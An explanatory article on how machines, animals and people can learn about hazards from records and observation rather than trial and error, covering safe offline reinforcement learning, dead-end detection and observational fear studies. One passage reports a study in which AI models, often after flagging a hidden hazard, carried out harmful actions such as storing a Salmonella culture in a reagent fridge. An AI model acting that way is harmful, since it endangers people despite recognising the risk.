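# Learning about hazards from observation instead of trial and error

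## Hazards, records and the ways to learn from them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves at a task by acting, receiving a score for the result and adjusting what it does next. The agent learns partly from its mistakes, because if it never tried a bad move, it would have no evidence that the move was bad. A mistake in a board game does no harm, since the agent can start a new game. But when a machine moves among people, some of its mistakes injure someone, and some can't be undone. Researchers have therefore asked how much an agent can learn about danger from records of what others did, before it takes any action of its own.

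Trial and error works on real machines when someone stands by to step in when the machine makes an error. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. Whenever the car left the lane and could not recover, the driver ended the attempt and returned the car to the middle of the lane. Newer systems still learn by trial and error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, let a language-model agent write control programs for real robots and revise them after each attempt. After one badly planned turn swung the rear of a wheeled household robot's base into a cabinet, the agent checked every base move against the area the base would sweep. The collision was acceptable because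 the robot hit a cabinet.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes an agent can make up for any error later, whereas a self-driving car "cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later". The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. Trying both doesn't help, because the first choice is permanent.

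Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action it has given up might lead to the best reward. They proved that any given event therefore either happens eventually or becomes something the agent can no longer cause, so the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward for ever. Practical learners aren't built to meet such a broad guarantee, and the theorem doesn't predict what will happen to any particular robot, but it is a good reason to doubt that exploration alone can teach an agent about fatal hazards.

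An agent can ask a human mentor for help, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, it must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that the agent can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as its mentor under further assumptions, chiefly that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. A recording also shows what a competent person did and costs far less than a mentor on call, but nobody can ask it a new question.

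### A cart and a loading dock

Suppose a warehouse owner wants a powered pallet cart to drive itself. One side of the warehouse has a loading dock, a raised platform with an open edge where lorries back up. The US workplace-safety agency OSHA warns in its *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift) eTool* that a fall from a dock in a forklift can be fatal, and its *Loading and Unloading* attributes many deaths to forklifts that overturned or fell from a dock and crushed a worker. The owner will not let the cart learn about the edge by driving over it, and the cart can learn only from recordings of human drivers on the same floor.

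Six terms describe the cart's problem. The notation is standard in safe reinforcement learning research, and most of it appears in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024).

- A state, *s*, is the situation at one moment: the cart's position, heading, speed and load, and whether the floor is wet.
- An action, *a*, is what the agent does in that state: so much steering, throttle or brake.
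- A policy, π(*a* | *s*), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.
- A reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is a number that scores progress on the task: say, 1 for each pallet delivered.
- A cost, *c*(*s*), is a number that marks harm or the breaking of a safety rule: 1 if the cart has gone over the edge, 0 otherwise.
- The behaviour policy, π_β(*a* | *s*), is the policy of whoever produced the recorded data, here the human drivers.

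(Some authors use the last term differently. For example, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), uses "behavioral policy" for any policy.) The world determines *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to the next state *s*′. In these terms, a hazard is a state or action with a non-negligible probability of leading to serious harm.

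Keeping cost separate from reward matters because a high reward could otherwise outweigh the falls. If the designer subtracted 100 points from the reward for each fall, a reckless policy that delivered 200 extra pallets per fall would beat a careful one. The usual remedy is a constraint. The agent maximises its expected total reward, E[Σ γ^t *r*_t], while keeping its expected total cost, E[Σ γ^t *c*_t], at or below a limit κ. Here *t* counts time steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A positive κ still allows an occasional fall because it limits only an average. Some researchers therefore set the limit at zero, as *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means the probability of a fall is zero.

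Offline reinforcement learning is learning a policy from a fixed log, with no further interaction. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the agent has a static dataset from an unknown behaviour policy, π_β. The agent must satisfy the cost limit while keeping its own policy within a set distance of π_β, which keeps it near actions that the drivers took. The behaviour policy is unknown because the log records the drivers' actions but not the rule or reasons behind them.

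### What the records contain

Logs with actions and outcomes are the richest kind of record. In *Monotone Viability Learning*, each logged step consists of the state, the action, the reward, the cost, the next state and a marker for a true ending. The marker distinguishes a run that ended because the cart fell from one that ended because the shift was over. An agent can use these entries to connect a driver's actions to their outcomes. The cost entry rarely comes from a sensor, so somebody has to decide what counts as harm and label it.

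Real logs contain less than the formal definition suggests, as car crash recorders show. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, set out to amend its rules for these recorders in *Event Data Recorders* (2024). Under the earlier rules, a recorder keeps the last five seconds before a crash at two samples a second. It must store speed, throttle and brake, but steering is optional. A study for NHTSA found that the recorders often missed the moment when the driver began to steer. This happened in 88% of crashes where a car left the road, 80% of rear-end collisions and 64% of crashes at intersections. Even a complete recording doesn't describe the road, so investigators need information about the junction from elsewhere to establish that a driver ran a red light. The 2024 rule raised the requirement to twenty seconds at ten samples a second, or about 200 samples instead of 10. *Event Data Recorders*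 (2026) then postponed the change, with a four-year phase-in from September 2028.

Video has the opposite strengths. A ceiling camera over the dock would show the edge, the puddle, the lorry pulling away and the pedestrian, all of which the cart's own sensors may miss. Video is also plentiful. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that internet video covers far more tasks and places than any robot dataset. It also notes that this video lacks action labels, rewards, markers for the end of an attempt, and information about force and touch. A viewer therefore sees the cart slow down but not the pedal, and has no direct sign of how well its tyres grip. An agent also cannot tell from unlabelled video which changes the driver caused and which would have happened anyway.

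Descriptions in language, such as safety manuals, incident reports and hospital notes, are the third kind of record and the only one in which the danger is often already named. The US injury surveillance system NEISS collects short narratives of roughly 500,000 injuries a year from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) drew on 338,265 cases from 2023 to produce safety questions for robots. Few cameras or vehicle logs could match that range of rare accidents. But language leaves out quantities. On its forklift page, OSHA tells drivers to slow down on the dock and to keep "a safe distance" from the edge, but gives neither a speed nor a distance. A human trainee can fill the gap from a lifetime of stopping and turning, while the cart has to get the numbers from another source.

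### Between the real world and the simulator

Passive observation means learning from data in which the learner did not choose the actions. The alternatives are firsthand trial, where the agent acts in the real environment and takes the consequences, and trial in a hand-built simulator, where it acts freely in a world that programmers wrote. The simulated cart can fall off the dock ten thousand times without hurting anyone, but it also learns the simulator's errors. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper presenting a walking robot for research, reports that policies can exploit inaccuracies in a simulator and fail to learn behaviour that transfers to the real machine, as happened in the project's early experiments. A cart that practised on a simulated floor with too much grip would brake too late on the real one.

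Passive observation involves real physics, like firsthand trial, and causes no new harm, like a simulator. Unlike either, it doesn't let the agent choose which actions to try. If no driver ever braked late beside the edge, the agent cannot find out what late braking does.

One can usually classify borderline cases by asking who chose the action and whether the outcome really happened. Reading a log of someone else's crash is passive observation for the agent, though the crash was firsthand trial for the driver. In a staged crash, such as the tests that US rules require a car's recorder to survive, the physics is real and engineers set the conditions beforehand. An agent that only reads the results is still a passive observer, but the data differ from an ordinary log because the conditions did not depend on a driver's judgement. If the agent requests the test itself, its learning is no longer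 passive.

A crash generated by a model is harder to classify. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used a video generator to turn hospital injury reports into clips of five to ten seconds in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. An agent that watches such a clip observes passively, but the event never took place, and the team had to discard clips that broke the laws of physics. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, trained a model on logged steps to predict what follows each action, then let the agent try actions and run into trouble inside it. This is trial in a simulator whose physics was learned from records (a learned world model) rather than written by programmers. Its predictions about the dock edge can be no more accurate than the records allow. The model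 also could not identify which of its predicted states were harmful, so the team described the safety rule in ordinary language and had a language model turn the description into a cost function.

### Three things to know about a hazard

The cart may need to learn which states are dangerous, such as being on the strip of floor beside the edge when the surface is wet. It may also need to learn which actions lead there, such as a sharp turn that swings its tail out towards the drop. Finally, it may need to learn how to escape, including whether to brake or steer away once the wheels have begun to slide, and how late is too late. A state in which the cart is still on the platform but no action helps is called a dead end. A manual can describe a danger without explaining how to escape it, and a log of skilled drivers might contain many good recoveries with no labels for what the drivers were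 recovering from.

Tests of AI models suggest that skill at one of the three does not guarantee skill at the others. Jindal and colleagues gave models short scenarios based on injury reports, including one about a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The three best models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury from four options 92% of the time on average. The best model scored 74% when asked whether a proposed action would remove the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged. That question also had four options, so guessing does not explain the difference. For the generated videos, Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment at which someone could still have prevented the injury. The best-performing model they describe was off by about three quarters of a second on average, in which time a cart moving at two metres a second covers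 a metre and a half. These models and their scores are now out of date, but the distinction between the questions is still useful.

Knowing about a hazard does not guarantee safe conduct. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six current models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hidden hazard, such as putting a *Salmonella* culture into a fridge meant for reagents. The models carried out the harmful action in 14% of cases when they answered in chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm, though only the three open-weight models showed this increase. In 73% of the unsafe episodes across all settings, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. Compliance explains part of this result, because a scripted operator pressed any model that refused, up to three times. Even so, the models could easily have acted safely by declining and telling a person. Ignorance of the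 hazard therefore explains only some of the failures, and better records would prevent only those.

Observation has four main limits for the cart, which must learn from recordings. Confounding, in which some factor such as a driver's skill affects both the action and its outcome, can make a dangerous manoeuvre look harmless. Video without action labels shows the cart's movements but not the commands that produced them. Distribution shift means the cart will meet loads, floors and positions that differ from those in the recordings. Careful drivers seldom fall off docks, so their records contain few examples of the accident the cart most needs to avoid.

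## How animals and people learn danger by watching

*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001), a review of research on fear, repeats an older argument that if animals had only trial and error, most would die before they knew which predators to avoid. Many learn from each other instead. *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) lists sheep, rats, cats, monkeys, mice and humans among the species that can learn to fear something by seeing how another animal behaves towards it. Not every species learns every danger this way. Domestic hens ate more of a good food after watching others peck at it, but experimenters did not find that hens learned to avoid foods by watching.

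### Monkeys and snakes

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild are afraid of snakes, but most of those raised in laboratories are not. *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in PsychTable's catalogue of proposed evolved traits, reports that Mineka, Keir and Price (1980) compared ten monkeys of each kind. Most of the wild-reared monkeys would not reach past a real or toy snake for food, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only mildly. The wild monkeys must have learned their fear in India before they were captured. Mineka, Cook and their colleagues suspected that they had learned it by watching other monkeys, because few would have survived an attack by a venomous snake.

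Researchers let laboratory-reared monkeys watch wild-reared ones react fearfully to snakes and calmly to wooden blocks. In a 1984 study by Mineka, Davidson and colleagues, five of six young monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching their parents. According to Ohman and Mineka, the observers in these experiments became nearly as afraid as the monkeys they had watched. Eight minutes of watching was enough for the full effect, even when the two animals were strangers. The fear had not faded three months later, although the observers had seen no snakes in between.

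The observers learned to fear snakes from another monkey's reaction, without ever seeing a snake bite anyone. The more frightened the other monkey was, the more fear they acquired. The reaction thus worked rather like a harm rating in a log, marking the snake as bad and indicating how bad. A driver slowing down near a dock edge is a much weaker sign of danger, and drivers slow down for many other reasons.

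Watching can also teach an animal that something is safe. Albert, Benke and Melzig (2026), in *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, describe a 1986 experiment in which Mineka and Cook first showed monkeys another monkey that stayed calm near a snake. When these monkeys later watched a frightened monkey, they acquired less fear than usual or none. Golkar and Olsson found a similar effect in people, who did not learn a fear by observation if they had first watched someone view the same images without a shock. This protection helps when the object is harmless, but it could lead an observer to ignore a good warning about a real danger. A machine that learns from recordings of experienced drivers working calmly beside a drop might make the same mistake.

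### How much the monkeys already knew

Monkeys evolved among snakes and may be ready to fear them at the slightest prompting, in which case the eight minutes of watching taught them much less than it seems. Cook and Mineka (1989) tested this idea with edited video in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*. They filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then replaced the snake with a smaller toy snake on one set of tapes and with brightly coloured artificial flowers on the other. The frightened behaviour was identical on both sets.

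Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower watched either snake tapes or flower tapes over twelve sessions. Before and after, the experimenters put food behind a clear box that held a toy snake or flowers. They timed how long each monkey took to reach over the box, up to a minute, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Afterward, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes hesitated and showed distress at the toy snakes. Those that had watched the flower tapes reached over the flowers as quickly as before. A second experiment, with twenty monkeys, gave the same result with a toy crocodile in place of the snake and a toy rabbit in place of the flowers.

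When Cook and Mineka used the same video images as signals for food, monkeys learned about flowers roughly as fast as about snakes, so the flowers were not simply hard to notice or remember. In another of their experiments, the model reacted to a snake and flowers shown together, so observers could not tell which one had frightened it. The observers learned to fear only the snake. In a group of 13 monkeys that saw a model fear flowers and stay calm beside snakes, two showed signs of having learned to fear snakes.

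The psychologist Graham Davey offered a different explanation in 1995. Some primates react differently to different predators, so the filmed monkeys may have been giving a reaction specific to snakes, which made no sense when shown with a flower. Ohman and Mineka reply that nobody has found predator-specific signals in rhesus monkeys, and that the laboratory animals had shown no earlier fear of snake-like shapes such as electrical cords. They add that a built-in link between one kind of fear reaction and snakes would support the evolutionary account.

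The objection is largely right about these experiments. The laboratory monkeys were barely afraid beforehand, so observation was necessary, but they also needed a predisposition that the tapes did not supply. Ohman and Mineka think that fears without such a predisposition can still be learned, but are harder to learn or easier to lose. A cart has no evolved predisposition to fear the edge of a loading dock, so if a record leaves it unclear which feature of a scene caused the alarm, the cart would need some other source of knowledge to pick out the edge.

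### People who watch others receive shocks

Experiments show that people can learn by watching to fear things that are not ancient threats. In the standard design, a volunteer watches another person, the demonstrator, see two images, one of which is often followed by something unpleasant. The experimenters then show the volunteer the same images and measure sweating, startle reactions or how strongly the volunteer expects the unpleasant event. Olsson and Phelps (2004) compared volunteers who received shocks themselves, volunteers who watched a demonstrator receive them and volunteers who were only told about them. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* (Cameron, Schlund and Dymond, 2015) reports that the sweating response was similar in all three groups. However, the image paired with shock was an angry face, which people may be as ready to fear as monkeys are to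 fear snakes.

Albert and colleagues used a blue square and a yellow circle, shapes that people can hardly have evolved to fear. Their 74 volunteers either watched a demonstrator whose breathing became difficult after one of the shapes appeared, or saw the shapes in front of an empty chair. Some saw the demonstrator look anxious and move his hand towards his throat, while others saw him stay calm. Both of these groups learned which shape predicted the breathlessness, but those who saw the empty chair did not. When the volunteers then experienced the breathlessness themselves, all three groups learned to fear the shape that preceded it, so watching the calm demonstrator did not prevent this. An exploratory analysis found a stronger startle reaction to that shape only among those who had watched the anxious demonstrator. This is weak evidence that his anxiety added anything, but the experiment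 clearly shows that people can learn what predicts an unpleasant event by watching someone who stays calm during it.

Children can learn about danger by watching others from an early age. *Watch and Learn* (2021), a review by Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner, reports that toddlers of 15 to 20 months learn to avoid things after seeing their mothers' fearful faces. Children aged 8 to 12 sweat more at a danger signal after watching a video of someone being conditioned to fear it, although in one study they could not say which signal was dangerous. According to the review, experimenters who show young children still pictures of frightened faces often have to add a spoken warning to produce lasting fear.

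People can learn a simple protective action by watching a film. Cameron and colleagues showed 54 volunteers circles of two sizes and gave them mild shocks after one size but not the other. Half of them then watched a four-minute film in which a man cancelled his shocks by clicking on the dangerous circle whenever a black border appeared. The others read instructions. Both groups later clicked about equally often. They also clicked on circles of intermediate size, more often the closer these were in size to the dangerous one. But the volunteers had already felt the shocks and knew how to click a mouse, so they only had to learn from the film when to click.

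### Kittens that watched without steering

An experiment on kittens suggests that some responses to danger need more than watching. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, Held and Hein (1963) studied ten pairs of littermates. Eight pairs lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, and the other two had earlier seen the laboratory while held in place. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a round enclosure with patterned walls. One kitten walked about in a harness, and a pivoted bar passed its movements on to a small gondola that carried the other. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten controlled how they changed.

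Held and Hein then ran three main tests. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws before touching it, moved an object towards its face to see whether it would blink, and put it on a visual cliff. The cliff was a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. From a board in the middle, a kitten could step down on the shallow side or on the side that looked like a drop. Every active kitten chose the shallow side in all twelve trials. The passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often, and they neither stretched out their paws nor blinked when their partners did.

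The passive kittens could see, though some later accounts call them blind. Their pupils responded to light, their eyes followed moving objects, and they put out their paws when something touched them. They could not yet use sight to guide their movements, but after 48 hours of running about in a lit room, they passed the paw and cliff tests.

Held and Hein's experiment, which researchers later imitated with pairs of learning programs, does not contradict the monkey studies. It did not test whether kittens can learn about a hazard from others, because neither kitten watched another animal fall or take fright. The passive kittens also had almost no ordinary experience of using sight to guide their movements, while the monkeys that learned to fear snakes had been moving about in the light all their lives. That experience may partly explain why the monkeys could learn by watching alone.

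### Infants at the edge of a drop

Researchers can't raise human infants in the dark, but infants start to crawl at different ages, which allows a similar comparison. In *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), Gibson and Walk tested 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months. All 27 who left the central board crawled over the shallow side, and only three also crawled over the deep side. These infants could already crawl, so the result did not show whether crawling had taught them to avoid the drop.

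Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, lowered infants of the same age towards the deep side of a visual cliff, a drop covered with clear glass, and recorded their heart rates. Heart rates rose in infants who could crawl but not in those who could not. Early crawlers may differ from late ones in other ways, so Dahl, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights*, randomly assigned some infants who could not yet crawl to practise driving a small motorised vehicle. Afterwards, the trained infants' heart rates rose at the drop, while those of untrained infants did not. This is good evidence that controlling their own movement changes how infants respond to a drop.

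Psychologists disagree about whether the response is fear. Adolph, Kretch and LoBue (2014), in *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, point out that infants who refuse to cross often look cheerful, explore the edge and try other ways down. They argue that infants learn what their bodies can manage. Excitement can also raise heart rate, so a faster heartbeat does not show that an infant is afraid. Ohman and Mineka raise a similar doubt about using sweating to measure fear in the shock experiments, because sweating also increases with attention and general arousal.

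In *Cliff or Step?*, Kretch and Adolph (2013) found further support for the second view. They used a real drop of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch the child. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers avoided drops that were too high for them, but infants of the same age who had just begun to walk repeatedly stepped over the edge. A general fear of heights should have carried over from crawling to walking. The infants' learning seems to have been tied to one way of moving, and they had to learn much of it again.

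Infants can use their mother's expression to decide whether to cross an apparent drop. Sorce, Emde and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, set the visual cliff to a moderate depth at which one-year-olds were unsure whether to cross. When the mother on the far side looked happy, 14 of 19 infants crossed, and when she looked afraid, none of 17 did. The experiment did not test whether the infants remembered the lesson afterward.

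### Knowing what to avoid and knowing how to move

These results are compatible because the learners had different tasks. A monkey that has learned to fear snakes only has to keep its hand back, and a volunteer who has watched the film only has to click. An infant at a drop has to judge its own balance, reach and strength against the height of the step, and it can learn little about those by watching someone else. So watching can teach a learner what to avoid, but fitting its own movements to the danger may take practice. The need for practice is less certain, because the kittens and infants were learning to use their bodies for the first time, and an experienced adult might need much less practice at a new edge.

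Hecht, Patterson and Barbey (2012), in *What can other animals tell us about human social cognition?*, distinguish learning whether an object is good or bad from imitation, which means reproducing both the result of an action and the movements that achieved it. The first is widespread among animals and doesn't require understanding what the other animal is trying to do. Imitation is rarer, and it doesn't guarantee understanding. In one experiment, chimpanzees watched a person open a puzzle box with a series of movements, some useless. They copied the useless movements when the box was opaque but left them out when it was transparent. Children kept copying them even after saying they knew the movements were useless.

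The pallet cart could learn from recordings of other drivers to stay away from the dock edge. To learn how late it can brake with its own tyres and a full load, it would probably need its own practice, like an infant who has just begun to walk. It could learn this from recordings only if they included the commands and resulting motion of a very similar cart.

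## Finding dead ends in logged actions and outcomes

The warehouse owner might obtain recordings from a very similar cart that list every command, the motion that followed, and a cost, which is 1 if the cart went over the edge of the dock and 0 otherwise. A program could easily learn to recognise the entries with a cost of 1, but by then the cart is already falling. The program has to find the last entry where the driver could still have prevented the fall, which comes earlier and has a cost of 0.

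### The last chance to brake

In a simple example, a cart drives straight towards the edge of a platform divided into cells. At each step the driver can raise or lower the speed by one or keep it the same, and the cart then moves as many cells as its new speed. It falls if it moves more cells than are free in front of it. When the driver brakes from speed 3, the cart moves 2 cells, then 1, then stops, so it needs 3 free cells. At speed 3 with only 2 free cells, the cart is still on the platform but in a dead end, because it will fall whatever the driver does.

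Braking from speed *v* takes *v*(*v* − 1)/2 cells. The states with at least that much room make up the feasible set, which contains every state from which some policy can keep the cart on the platform for ever.

| Speed | Free cells needed to stop | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 free cells |
| 3 | 3 | 0 to 2 free cells |
| 4 | 6 | 0 to 5 free cells |

The number of steps between the last chance to avoid a fall and the fall itself varies, so a programmer can't reliably find dead ends by marking the last two entries before every fall. Suppose a driver approaches at speed 3 with 6 free cells and never brakes. The log shows 6 free cells, then 3, then 0, then a fall, with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Marking the last two entries before the fall would wrongly include the one with 3 free cells, where the driver could still have stopped. The same rule would miss some dead ends.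 A cart at speed 4 with 5 free cells is certain to fall, but if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the fall comes only at the third step.

### Working backwards from the fall

A learner can find the dead ends by starting from the falls. Let *h*(*s*) be +1 if the cart has gone over the edge and −1 while it is on the platform. The feasible value of a state is then

*V*\*(*s*) = min over policies π of [ max over times *t* of *h*(*s*_t) ].

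The maximum picks out the worst moment of a run, and the minimum picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. The value is −1 if some policy keeps the cart on the platform for ever and +1 if none does, so the feasible set consists of the states with *V*\*(*s*) ≤ 0. Control theorists call this kind of analysis Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It leads to a rule for working backwards, in which *s*′ is the state that follows action *a*:

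*V*\*(*s*) = max{ *h*(*s*), min over *a* of *V*\*(*s*′) }.

When the cart is at speed 2 with no free cells, braking moves it 1 cell, over the edge, and the other two actions move it further. Every next state scores +1, so this state scores +1 too. One step earlier, the cart is at speed 3 with 2 free cells. Braking leads to the state just scored, and the other two actions send the cart over the edge, so this earlier state also scores +1.

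With 3 free cells, however, braking takes the cart to speed 2 with 1 free cell, then to speed 1 with none, and then to a stop on the last cell, where it can stay. All of these states score −1. Keeping speed 3 would bring the cart to the edge with no free cells, a state that scores +1. From these scores, the learner can now identify this as the last chance to stop and braking as the action needed.

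This method can combine runs by different drivers. Suppose one driver at speed 3 with 3 free cells brakes once, reaching speed 2 with 1 free cell, then stops braking and falls. Another driver starts at speed 2 with 1 free cell and stops in time. No driver in the log stopped from speed 3 with 3 free cells, but the two runs together show that it is possible.

The backward rule has a gap, which the stopped cart exposes. Its best action is to stay where it is, so the rule makes its value depend on itself, and any number from −1 to +1 satisfies the equation. Researchers close the gap with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The result is the feasible Bellman operator, which updates an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of taking action *a* in state *s*:

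*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ max{ *h*(*s*), min over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) }.

Repeated updates now converge to a single value, which is −1 for the stopped cart, but distant falls count for less. A dead end *k* steps from its fall scores 2γ^*k* − 1. With γ = 0.99, the state at speed 3 with 2 free cells scores 0.96, but a dead end more than 68 steps from its fall would get a negative score and be wrongly classified as safe.

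When engineers know exactly how a machine moves, they can do this calculation on a grid of all its states, though the grid soon becomes too large. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks to approximate the values from logged steps. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the same idea to cars in extreme manoeuvres, where the grid would be too large and nobody can let the learner practise.

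### Zero violations or a budget

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses the looser rule introduced earlier, a limit κ on the expected total cost. This framework is called the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The limit applies to the average over all shifts. If κ is 0.05 falls per shift and one day in ten is wet, a policy that leads to no falls on dry days but one fall in half of all shifts on wet days complies.

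Methods of this kind usually maximise reward minus λ times a safety penalty, and raise the weight λ when the policy's total penalty exceeds its limit. Adjusting λ and the policy together often makes training unstable. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this instability by switching between a few fixed values of λ. Two values worked well, and using more than five added little.

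In principle, a budget of zero would forbid the same falls as the feasible set. But estimates are never exact, and because expected cost is never below zero, the smallest overestimate makes a safe state appear to break a zero limit. The feasible value puts safe states at −1 and dead ends near +1, which leaves room for error on both sides of the boundary. Zheng and colleagues tested the difference by replacing the feasible value with expected cost in their method, FISOR. Reward fell on all eight simulated robot tasks. On one, in which a car has to drive fast within limits, it fell from 0.73 to −0.33, on a scale where 0 and 1 are reference scores for poor and good runs.

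A budget still makes sense for small harms that add up, such as tyre wear. The zero-violation rule also doesn't help when every state carries some risk. If the cart's brakes might fail at any moment, the feasible set contains no states in which the cart is moving, so the learner needs to know how large each risk is.

### Treatments that lead to dead ends

Intensive care is a setting of this kind, since a patient may die even with the best possible treatment. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for it called Dead-end Discovery. The paper defines a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do. This is narrower than the control theorists' infeasible state, which requires only that no policy can bring the risk to zero. If the cart's brakes failed three times in ten on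 a wet patch, the patch would be infeasible but not a dead end in the medical sense.

The method gives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 for everything else, including recovery, with no discount. The total reward for a patient is therefore −1 or 0, and its expected value is minus the probability of death. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total if doctors give treatment *a* to a patient in state *s* and the best possible treatments from then on. Then −*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the lowest probability of death achievable after treatment *a*. The actual probability is higher if the later treatments are worse than the best ones.

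Three kinds of death add up to this probability. Suppose a treatment kills 10% of patients at once and sends 50% into dead ends. The other 40% could still survive, but a quarter of them will die even with the best care. The total is 10% + 50% + 10%, so −*Q* is 0.7.

Fatemi and colleagues then ask how often a policy may choose such a treatment. They require that if a treatment leads to immediate death or a dead end with probability λ or more, the policy must choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. Here λ is 0.6, so the limit is 40%. Nobody can observe λ directly, because no record marks which patients had entered a dead end. But the policy will always meet the requirement if it obeys

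π(*a* | *s*) ≤ 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*).

In the example this cap is 30%, which is stricter than necessary because −*Q* also includes patients who later die through bad luck.

The cap can be used to identify treatments to avoid without finding the best one, which would take far more data. By itself it is a weak safeguard, since a policy could still give this treatment to three patients in ten when a harmless alternative was available. In a true dead end, −*Q* is 1 and the cap is zero for every treatment, so no policy can satisfy the rule, and it can only help before that point.

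Because the first network's estimates contain errors, Fatemi and colleagues trained a second network with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else. This network estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery, which is zero in a dead end. The method flags a state or treatment only if the first network estimates a high risk of death and the second estimates a low chance of recovery. This guards against errors that affect only one network, but both learn from the same records, so bias in those records may affect both.

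Fatemi and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid world. Once an agent enters a certain region of the grid, it wanders for a random number of steps and then reaches a "death gate", whatever moves it chooses. Even before training was complete, thresholds of −0.7 for the first network and 0.7 for the second separated this region from the rest of the grid with few errors.

### What the sepsis records showed

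The main study used hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, which the researchers averaged over four-hour periods. They sorted treatments into 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network condensed each patient's history into a state, and the two networks described above estimated the risks. Deaths were rare, so every training batch of 64 entries included two final entries from patients who died. The researchers tested the system on 2,942 patients left out of training.

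The researchers red-flagged a patient's state when the estimated minimum risk of death was at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was at most 75%. They used the median estimate over the 25 treatments because the estimate for the best treatment was too prone to error. The criteria for a red flag are much weaker than those for a dead end, where the risk of death is 100% even with the best treatment. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

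They report that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The false positive rate at that point was 0.6%. Among the patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The flags help predict who will die, but they missed many of the deaths, and only 13.9% of the patients who died had a red flag throughout their last eight hours.

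Fatemi and colleagues also lined up 151 patients by the time of their first flag, either red or yellow, with yellow meaning lower risk. The estimates began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the flag. They conclude that their method can detect deterioration 4 to 8 hours ahead of observed clinical interventions, and suggest that riskier treatments may explain the delay. On average, at least five of the 25 treatments looked safer than the one the doctors chose. But in the same averaged records, doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply just as the estimates began to worsen. This would happen if the treatments were doing harm, but also if doctors were responding to patients already getting worse for reasons the 44 measurements did not capture.

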